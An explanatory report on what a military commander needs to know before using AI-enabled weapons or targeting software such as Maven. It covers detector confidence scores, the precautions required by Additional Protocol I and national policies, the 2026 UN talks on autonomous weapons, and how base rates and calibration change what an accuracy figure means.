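# What a military commander needs to know before deploying a weapon with AI components, and how a technical advisor could help

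## What does a commander decide when sending an AI-enabled weapon into use?

An AI-enabled weapon uses a trained model for a function that affects what it strikes, such as finding, classifying or tracking targets. The Lancet, a drone that Russian forces have used widely in Ukraine, is a reported example. It is a loitering munition, which means it circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with publicly documented unmanned or AI functions, from small drones to planning software, and counts 14 of them as deployed by 2024. The commander is the officer who authorises the use of an AI-enabled weapon and answers for what it hits.

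Militaries had weapons that found their own targets long before machine learning. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe weapons of that generation as predictable. An engineer could write down the Harpy's rule, which is roughly to fly at any radar of a certain kind that is transmitting. Nobody can write down such a rule for a modern image classifier, because engineers didn't program one. They supplied examples, and a training procedure adjusted the model until its outputs matched them. A commander therefore has to rely on evidence of how the model behaved in tests.

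### From sensor to engagement

Suppose a loitering munition uses a daylight camera to search for mobile rocket launchers. The camera records the scene as a grid of pixels, each stored as numbers, with about two million pixels in a high-definition frame. At long range a launcher may cover only 30 by 15 pixels, so the weapon has to identify it from those 450 pixels. Haze, a low sun or a tarpaulin changes their values.

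The frame goes into the trained model, a long calculation with millions of adjustable values. During development, engineers ran it on many images in which people had marked the launchers by hand, and adjusted the values until the model's marks mostly matched the human ones. In the field, the model runs the same calculation on new images. For each object it finds, it outputs a box around the object, a label such as "launcher", and a number between 0 and 1.

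That number is the confidence score. In a common design the model first computes a raw value z for the label, which can be any number at all, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw value of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a raw value of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula guarantees only that the score falls between 0 and 1. A score of 0.88 means an 88 per cent chance of a real launcher only if testers have checked many boxes with that score and found launchers in 88 of every hundred, and only in conditions like those of the test. An object of a kind absent from the training images can also get a high score. If those images showed launchers and empty fields but no logging trucks, the pixels of a logging truck may well resemble a launcher's much more than a field's.

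Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports or acts on a detection. Suppose one frame produces four boxes with scores of 0.91, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.33. The system reports three of them if the threshold is 0.5 but only one if it is 0.8, and the operator (the person who runs the weapon under the commander's orders) may never learn about the others. Raising the threshold removes both mistaken detections and detections of real launchers, so precision (the share of marked objects that really are targets) tends to rise while recall (the share of real targets that the system finds) tends to fall.

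Tracking software links the box around a vehicle in one frame to the box in the next, so that the weapon follows one vehicle instead of treating each sighting as separate. Ordinary programmed logic then checks whether the object is inside the permitted area, whether the time limit has run out, and whether the label is on the target list. If the results allow an attack, the system either shows the detection to a person and waits, or it attacks. None of these checks corrects an earlier mistake, so a logging truck mislabeled "launcher" passes the area check as easily as a real launcher does.

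### Weapons that engage and software that advises

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons differ in the last step. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains the most detailed public definitions. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if the operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of tanks, for example, but not any tank of a certain model. Neither definition mentions AI. An AI-enabled weapon can fit either one, and some writers class even landmines as autonomous weapons.

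These definitions may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

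An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to propose or rank targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. It need not be part of a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare it with an autonomous weapon across the four phases of a targeting cycle: setting goals, developing targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. The autonomous weapon works only in the third phase. Decision-support software can work in all four, though they think its use for setting goals is still more aspiration than fact. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software leads to harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

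How much protection a human reviewer gives depends on how they check each target. Suppose a detector marks 100 objects as launchers and ten of them are something else. An autonomous weapon with enough munitions attacks all ten. A reviewer who catches eight of the errors prevents eight of those attacks, but one who has seen the software be right all week, has thirty seconds for each case and approves everything prevents none. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that, together with speed, it can turn decision-support software into what is effectively an autonomous weapon.

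The boundary can also move within one system. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe loitering munitions that shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. The commander's questions about the two kinds of system therefore overlap heavily. The commander asks whether an autonomous weapon's behaviour after launch is foreseeable, and whether the staff will catch the errors of decision-support software. Both answers depend on knowing how often and where the detector is wrong.

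### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, is the best-documented decision-support system in use. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its main software integrator. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a fairly full public account of its functions.

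Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around each potential target. Analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels. When a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen. Language models, added more recently, answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help to develop courses of action.

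That sequence includes at least two kinds of AI advice, one about what an object is and one about what to hit it with, and either can be wrong independently of the other. The detection models are also a separate product from the platform that displays their detections, so an officer who trusts Maven may not know which model identified an object. For some years the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, produced computer-vision models for Maven while another Pentagon office paid for the platform's licences.

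Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, CSIS reports. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, on 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is roughly 340 a day, or one every four minutes, across the whole force. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with Maven and about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that the software speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but its figures are about speed and staffing and don't show how many of the yellow boxes were wrong or how many of those errors the analysts caught.

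### Who knows what

The knowledge that would settle such a question sits with several people, most of whom the commander will never meet.

| Person | Knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What images the model learned from, which labels it can give, where it did badly in the laboratory | Where, and against whom, forces will use it |
| Tester | How it performed on the test range or test data | How it performs anywhere else |
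| Weapons reviewer (the lawyer who examines a new weapon for the state before its use) | Whether the weapon, as its makers describe it, can comply with the law, and on what conditions | The circumstances of a particular operation |
| Commander | The mission, the enemy, the civilians nearby, the alternatives | How the model was built and tested |
| Operator | What the screen showed yesterday and which alerts turned out false | Why they were false |

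In practice, responsibilities are divided less neatly than the table shows. In the United States the military departments design the weapons, run the tests, arrange the legal reviews and certify that operators have been trained, while separate Pentagon offices set the test standards and oversee the work. Blanchard and Bruun discuss the "many hands" problem, in which it becomes hard to hold any one person responsible for a weapon's behaviour because it reflects choices by many people over many years. Dividing the work among so many people also makes it hard for a commander to find the person who can answer a question. The offices themselves change too. The Pentagon moved oversight of Maven to its Chief Digital and AI Office in March 2026, and by November that office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger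 after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts are pressing the renamed office to publish the kind of information its predecessor did.

### Four decisions, two of them the commander's

Deploying an AI-enabled weapon takes at least four decisions, and different people make them.

Defence ministries and the armed services decide whether to buy a weapon. For most autonomous weapons in the United States, three senior officials must agree before formal development starts: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A field commander can do little more than tell them what forces need.

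Fielding a weapon means making it available for operational use, rather than for tests and exercises. The same group decides again at this stage, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The Department of Defense exempts several classes of weapon from this senior review and puts them through the ordinary approval process instead. These include semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems that fire at incoming threats under an operator's supervision. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it is unclear whether its approvals apply to targeting software such as Maven. CSIS argues for treating the whole software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

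The commander decides whether to use an approved weapon at a given place and time against a given enemy, and also for how long, with what settings and who will operate it. American combatant commanders, the officers in charge of the large regional and functional commands, must use such weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval. This is difficult because use can gradually move beyond what was approved without anyone deciding that it should, and a commander cannot notice this without knowing what the original approval covered. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, give the example of Maven, which started as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. They think this change may call for a new legal review.

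The decision to strike also belongs to the commander, or to someone with authority from the commander. With decision-support software, this decision stays separate from the decision to deploy, because a person approves or rejects a proposed target. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no separate decision to strike. Blanchard and Bruun note that users have to make their legal assessments before they activate the weapon, and that these assessments can become outdated if the surroundings change or the mission is long. For example, refugees may enter the search area an hour after launch. When there is no separate decision to strike, the commander in effect approves a class of strikes in advance without seeing any of them, so any information the commander needs about the weapon has to be available beforehand.

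### The advisors and what the commander needs from them

Commanders make these decisions with help from advisors. The legal advisor, a military lawyer, advises on the law of armed conflict and related law. The policy advisor is an official who advises on government policy and the political consequences of an action. A technical advisor on the commander's staff would explain what an AI-enabled system can and cannot do in the planned use.

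A commander needs four kinds of knowledge about the weapon. Accuracy is how often the system marks the right things and how often it marks the wrong ones. Test conditions are the places, weather, sensors, targets and enemy behaviour behind the accuracy figure. Together they form the operating envelope, the range of conditions for which there is test evidence. Failure modes are the ways the system goes wrong, which for the launcher-hunting munition might include decoys, a jammed link or the logging truck. Settings are whatever someone can still change before or during use, such as the threshold, the search area, the time limit or the need for a person's approval. Each is of little use without the others. For example, an accuracy figure measured on a desert range at a threshold of 0.8 does not show how accurate the weapon will be over a forest at a threshold of 0.5.

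## What do law and policy require a commander to understand?

The law of armed conflict requires people to do certain things before and during an attack, and they can't do most of them without knowing something about the weapon. No treaty lists what a commander must know about it. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Its rules on attacks apply to AI-enabled weapons as they do to other weapons, although it was written long before anyone put a trained model into one.

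### Precautions before and during an attack

Article 57 of the Protocol applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the commander and much of the staff. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the things they attack are military objectives. When decision-support software draws a box around a vehicle, the strength of that evidence depends on how often such boxes are wrong in similar places. An officer who doesn't know that error rate can't tell whether the box confirms a target or only suggests where to look.

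Verification is harder with an autonomous weapon because the commander has to approve its strikes before seeing any particular target. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), from the campaign group Article 36, quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s description of such a weapon as striking on the basis of a general "target profile". The commander can check beforehand whether the things likely to match the profile, within the search area and time limit, are military objectives. For the launcher-hunting munition, that means knowing what else the model classifies as a launcher and whether any such objects are in those woods.

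The same people must take feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. If artillery, a remotely piloted drone and a loitering munition could all destroy the launcher, the commander needs some idea of how each could fail near a village. The commander must also refrain from attacking if they expect the incidental civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A strike on a bus that the software misidentified as a launcher is a different problem, because the passengers are inside the object being attacked. Verifying the target is the step that should prevent such a strike.

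Forces must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. A commander who counts on being able to do this has to know whether the weapon can receive orders after launch and whether anyone will be watching its camera feed.

The word "feasible" limits the duties to verify targets and to choose means carefully, but the Protocol doesn't define it. When the United Kingdom ratified, it declared that the word means "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, military as well as humanitarian. It added that commanders have to make decisions based on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". A headquarters with time and a spare drone therefore has to do more than a platoon under fire.

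Attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must presume that the person is, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for homes, schools and other normally civilian objects. Neither rule specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. Even if testing had shown that a confidence score of 0.88 means 12 per cent doubt, a commander could not tell from the treaty whether 12 per cent is enough to trigger it.

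### The weapons review

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The reviewers need a good deal of technical knowledge, including what the weapon does in tests and how its makers expect it to be used. They may well conclude that a munition is lawful to use against ships on the open sea but not over a town.

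A commander needs that conclusion, but Article 36 does not require states to publish the review or send it to the field. A state could therefore review a weapon carefully without telling the officer who uses it what conditions the review set. The commander can ask for the review, or at least its conditions, from the legal advisor whom Article 82 requires states to make available.

It is also unclear which software the duty to review weapons covers. A program that ranks targets for a person to approve might count as a "means or method of warfare", or a ministry might treat it as an office tool and never review it.

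### Answering for subordinates

Under Articles 86 and 87, commanders must prevent, suppress and report breaches by those under their command, and make sure these people know their obligations. Commanders are liable for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was happening or about to happen, and did not do what they feasibly could to stop it.

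Under this wording, a commander's liability depends largely on what information had already reached them. In a 2001 judgment about the Čelebići prison camp, the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander isn't criminally liable merely for failing to look for information. The commander must have had some warning from the information available. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, has a stricter test for military commanders, who can also be liable if they "should have known".

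Suppose a log shows that one operator approved 200 targets, spending five seconds on each, and that three of them turned out to be buses. A commander who reads the log has a warning and must act on it. Under the Čelebići reading, a commander who never asks for logs may be in a better legal position, which would give commanders an odd incentive to avoid records the software already keeps.

These articles are also difficult to apply to AI because they require a breach by a subordinate, and a weapon is not a subordinate. If an autonomous weapon hits a bus and nobody intended it or was reckless about it, there may be no crime by any person for which the commander could be held responsible. The commander still has their own duties under Article 57, and the state is still responsible for what its armed forces do.

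### Which states the Protocol binds

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, China, Ukraine and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not joined. Most governments and lawyers regard the core precautions in Article 57 as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't joined the Protocol. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, but not every detail of the Protocol.

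Article 36 is less clearly customary law. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy, and many states that have joined are not known to have a regular review procedure. An officer in a coalition may therefore receive a weapon from an ally that reviewed it under different rules or did not review it.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers commonly judge such decisions afterwards by the standard of the reasonable commander, asking what a competent officer would have done in the same position with the same information. An early example is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to Finnmark in northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him there. They didn't come as he feared, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the danger had looked real to him at the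 time.

Later cases put more weight on how the officer used the information. In trying Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked in 2003 what "a reasonably well-informed person" in his circumstances could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. A committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia went further, writing that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them. That second duty leads naturally to the question of how good those technical means are.

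The committee also considered a case that closely resembles a bad AI recommendation. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. An intelligence officer had worked out its position on a map using a method too rough for aiming bombs, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not show the embassy at its current address. The committee thought that the aircrew bore no responsibility for the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information.

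A commander could make a similar argument about a model that somebody else trained, but the comparison is limited. The committee was considering prosecution, so its opinion doesn't show that the checks were good enough. A commander also gets less warning of a single wrong address than of a fault in software that has marked trucks as launchers all week.

Suppose a brigade's decision-support software marks a vehicle at the edge of a wood as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.88, and proposes a drone strike. The image is twenty minutes old, a village lies 300 metres away, and nobody is firing rockets. What would a reasonable commander ask before deciding?

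The commander would probably first want to know whether the vehicle is still there, and then whether anything apart from the image points to a launcher, such as a radar track of an earlier launch or an intercepted radio message. A second screen that repeats the same model's output adds no evidence. The commander would also want to know whether anyone has tested the software over woodland, what it has mistaken for launchers before, and who is likely to be near the vehicle. An analyst can look at the image in a minute, and a drone can fly over again. With so little to lose by waiting, a commander who asked none of these questions would struggle to claim to have done everything feasible.

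Now suppose rockets from the wood are landing on a town. People may die with each minute spent checking, so a reasonable commander might strike based only on the image and the direction of the fire.

Or suppose the developer knew that the model mistakes logging trucks for launchers. If the developer never told anyone outside the company, the commander is probably not at fault for missing the problem, though someone else may be. If the warning was on page 40 of a manual that the headquarters had, it was arguably "reasonably available", and the commander would find it harder to defend not knowing.

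The standard is based on what competent officers normally do, which is a weakness here because there is little settled practice with AI. If every headquarters approves proposals in thirty seconds, a defendant can argue that thirty seconds is normal. The leading cases are about shelling, sniping and scorched earth, and they give little guidance on which questions an officer must ask about a model.

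### What the policies add

Government policies cover understanding in more detail than the treaties do. The central requirement of US Directive 3000.09 is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires the armed services to set up training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. This wording, which explicitly names commanders, is the most specific in any of the policies compared here.

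Even so, the directive places the duty to train on the services and doesn't say what an officer must be able to explain or answer before using the weapon. Those who authorise its use must do so "with appropriate care". The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". This wording comes from the January 2023 version. The deadline for updating it passed in early September 2026, so an officer should check which version is in force before relying on this wording.

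The British equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers AI across British defence, including decision-support software that the American directive may not cover. It implements principles from 2022, one of which requires relevant individuals to "appropriately" understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. The ministry explained in 2022 that the level of understanding depends on the person's role, and may include what the system is for, where it works, when not to use it, how well it performs and how it fails. This list is close to the accuracy, test conditions and failure modes that a commander needs to know, but the ministry wrote only that understanding "may" include these things, and left others to decide what each post requires.

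In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. The one on explainability and traceability is that AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". This describes the software, so a system with excellent documentation could satisfy the principle even if the commander using it had read none of that documentation.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though it isn't legally binding. It says states should train the personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them make judgments that fit the context and to reduce automation bias. Commanders are clearly among those who "approve the use" of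 military AI.

| Policy | Who should understand | How much | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders | Functioning, capabilities and limitations, in realistic conditions | Binding within the US Department of Defense |
| JSP 936 | "Relevant individuals" | "Appropriately", depending on role | Binding within British defence |
| NATO principles | Not specified | The software must be "appropriately understandable" | Political commitment by the allies |
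| Political Declaration | People who use AI or approve its use | "Sufficiently" for judgment in context | Not legally binding |

An inspector relying only on the wording of these policies could not fail a commander who had received just an hour's briefing on what a munition is for and how to stop it, even if another commander using the same munition had spent two weeks with the test reports and watched it make mistakes. The policies don't specify whether an hour is "sufficient" or "appropriate", so the inspector would need a separate training standard for that weapon and that post.

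### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on "elements" of a possible international instrument.

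GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), says that states should ensure that the capabilities and limitations of these weapons "are understood", along with their likely effects in different circumstances. To do so, states should test the weapons with realistic simulations, train operators and those in the chain of command, and provide interfaces that people can understand. The draft also has a stricter rule, which prohibits using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. A commander who had no idea what the weapon would do in the planned area would have trouble meeting that condition.

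States were still arguing over these words the day before the group finished. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's session, records a dispute about a clause that called for systems to be adequately reliable, predictable and traceable. The chair had already removed "explainable", which Chile, Peru, Austria and Pakistan regretted. The United States preferred to delete the whole clause, and Israel agreed, saying it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to compliance with the law. Turkey objected that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system. Pakistan answered that it wasn't asking for absolute predictability, but could not see how anyone could be held accountable without traceability.

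In United Nations transcripts, a speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining reliability as the probability that the system functions correctly, and predictability as people's ability to reliably anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions of use. Neither definition gives a number for how reliable or predictable a system must be. At another session, Australia suggested judging a system by purpose, so that it is predictable and explainable enough if it can inform human judgment and keep the weapon's effects within the law. That test is sensible, but someone still has to decide when a particular system has passed it.

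The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised it at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to his summary, the report requires that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". If the summary follows the text, the change from "are understood" matters to a commander, because a weapon that can be understood may still be used by people who don't understand it.

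The report may also affect weapons reviews. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that the looser phrase could cover sensors and analysis software merely because they can feed information into a targeting process. States might then have to review them under Article 36, though Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

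Turkey put the limits of its agreement on record on the last evening, according to another United Nations transcript. In its view, "must" in the report refers only to obligations that a state already has, and "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch was disappointed that the report left out some of the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

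International talks on autonomous weapons have not yet added to what the law requires commanders to understand. Support for negotiations was broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports a Peruvian proposal to complete a draft protocol by 2028 and a UN vote on 29 October in which 163 countries backed a resolution on the subject. The deciding conference, held in Geneva in November, did not authorise treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers. The expert group will instead draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

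### Whether the existing duties are enough

Russia told the September meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The United States favoured voluntary norms at the November conference. Whatever other motives these governments have, there is a reasonable argument behind this position. Legal terms like "feasible" have stayed in use through several generations of weapons because they don't mention technology. Commanders also use tools they couldn't explain, such as satellite navigation, and act on intelligence from sources they'll never meet. The legal test is whether they had good grounds to expect a lawful result.

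Austria answered that without more legal clarity, each country will arrive at its own interpretation. This seems likely, since national policies already differ on who has to understand the system. Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible" in the draft's paragraph on human judgment, because in intense fighting a force could say that supervision was not feasible and carry on without it. A force could similarly buy a system too fast for anyone to study it, then claim there was no time to understand it.

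Some critics go further and claim that a commander can't lawfully rely on a system nobody can explain. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, calls users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control. At the September session, Switzerland asked how anyone can comply with the law without being able to predict a weapon's effects, for instance when estimating harm to civilians.

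A commander can predict what a system will do without being able to explain why it does it. He or she may not know why a model labels a vehicle "launcher" and still know, from several hundred trials in similar woods, how often the label is wrong and which vehicles the model tends to mislabel. For many decisions that would be more useful than an account of the model's inner workings. A commander with neither such trials nor a second source to check the target has little basis for the verification that Article 57 requires. Much of the disagreement about opaque systems is therefore about whether test results can substitute for an explanation, and how closely the tests have to match the planned use.

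## What does an accuracy figure tell a commander?

The test result most likely to reach a commander is a single percentage. A maker may advertise a vehicle detector as "95 per cent accurate", which normally means 95 of every 100 answers it gave in testing were right. A detector with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the vehicles it marks as targets.

### One search, four counts

Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 vehicles in a district, of which 20 are military and 980 are civilian. The detector finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the civilian ones as military. It therefore marks 18 military and 49 civilian vehicles, and leaves 2 military and 931 civilian vehicles unmarked.

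| | Really military | Really civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as military | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not marked | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds: 18 / (18 + 2) = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks: 49 / (49 + 931) = 5%.
- Precision is the share of marked objects that really are targets: 18 / (18 + 49) = about 27%.
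- The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the system examines: 20 / 1,000 = 2%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (18 + 931) / 1,000 = about 95%.

The advertised 95 per cent accuracy is true even though 49 of the 67 marked vehicles are civilian. The figure is high because most vehicles are civilian and the detector correctly leaves most of those unmarked. A useless program that never marked anything would be more accurate, at 98 per cent.

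Recall and precision are easy to confuse in speech. "It identifies 90 per cent of targets" (recall) sounds much like "90 per cent of what it identifies are targets" (precision), but in this district the precision is 27 per cent. An officer choosing which marked vehicles to strike needs to know the precision. An officer about to send a convoy through the district cares more about the two military vehicles the detector missed.

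### The same detector in another district

Now suppose the drone flies over a different district, where 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. The detector finds 180 of them and wrongly marks 40 of the 800 civilian vehicles. Its precision rises to 180 / 220, or about 82 per cent, even though the software is unchanged and its accuracy has fallen slightly, from 94.9 to 94 per cent.

The general formula is:

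precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

As a shortcut, an officer can divide recall by the false-positive rate on paper, which here gives 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A mark from this detector multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 18. Those odds rise from 1:49 to 18:49 in the first district and from 1:4 to 18:4 in the second.

| Base rate | Precision of this detector |
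|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 95% |

The developer can't supply the base rate, because it depends on the place and the day. The commander's intelligence staff have to estimate it, and may only be able to give a range. If they think between 1 and 5 per cent of the vehicles are military, the precision is between 15 and 49 per cent.

The base rate also changes during an operation. Once the commander's forces have destroyed ten of the 20 military vehicles in the first district, the detector will find nine of the remaining ten and still mark 49 civilian vehicles, so precision drops to about 16 per cent. A staff that trusted the detector more after a successful first day would be doing so just as its marks became less reliable.

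Some American planners rely on a high base rate of hostile vessels. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, describes their argument in a podcast with a former Pentagon adviser (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026). They argue that in a war in the Pacific, commercial ships would have had time to leave a given box of sea and everything still in it would count as hostile, so an algorithm that could detect only that something was there would be good enough. Such an algorithm has a false-positive rate near 100 per cent, since it marks any civilian vessel it detects, and its precision equals the base rate. Civilians are therefore protected only if they have left. If one vessel in ten is a fishing boat whose crew missed the warning, one attack in ten is on a fishing boat. Manson adds that the planners would also have to keep their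 own vessels out of danger.

Searches of satellite images usually have the opposite problem. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), compared his analysts' work with airport face scanning. Travellers present themselves to the scanner voluntarily, he said, and the face fills about 80 per cent of the picture. His analysts look for objects that someone is probably trying to hide and that may fill only 0.00002 per cent of the picture, a figure he meant as a rough one.

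That kind of search has no fixed number of non-targets, because any patch of ground might produce a false mark. Testers can instead count false marks per square kilometre. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, Maven was still producing ten false marks per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give 1,000 false marks. If the area held 20 launchers and the software found 18 of them, fewer than 2 per cent of its marks would be launchers.

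### When does 0.94 mean 94 per cent?

All these measures describe a whole set of detections, but a commander wants to know how likely a single detection is to be correct. A model gives each detection a confidence score, such as 0.94 for a particular vehicle. The commander can read that score as the probability that the detection is correct only if the model is calibrated, which means that its scores match how often it is right.

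To check this, testers run the model on images that it did not learn from and for which they know the truth, sort the detections into bands by score, and work out how many in each band are correct. An invented model might give these results:

| Score | Detections checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 200 | 112 | 56% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 134 | 67% |
| 0.92 to 0.96 | 200 | 150 | 75% |

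A detection that this model scores at 0.94 has about a 75 per cent chance of being right. The scores are still useful, since detections with higher scores are correct more often, but they are too high throughout. Engineers can often fix that without retraining the model. A score of 0.94 comes from a raw value z of about 2.75. If they divide every raw value by 2.5 before converting it into a score, 2.75 becomes 1.1 and the score becomes 0.75. The new scores better reflect how often detections are correct, but the ranking of detections doesn't change, so the model is no better at telling a launcher from a truck.

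Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful either. A model that gave each of the 1,000 vehicles in the first district a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, because 2 per cent of them are military, but its scores wouldn't help anyone tell the military vehicles from the rest.

The base rate matters here as well. Suppose testers calibrated a model on images in which one vehicle in five was military, and a commander uses it where only one in fifty is. In the test, a score of 0.94 meant odds of about 15.7 to 1 that the vehicle was military. Where the commander uses it, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 4, roughly a twelfth of what they were. The operator's screen still shows 0.94, but the score now means odds of about 1.3 to 1, or a 56 per cent chance, even if the vehicles look exactly as they did in the test.

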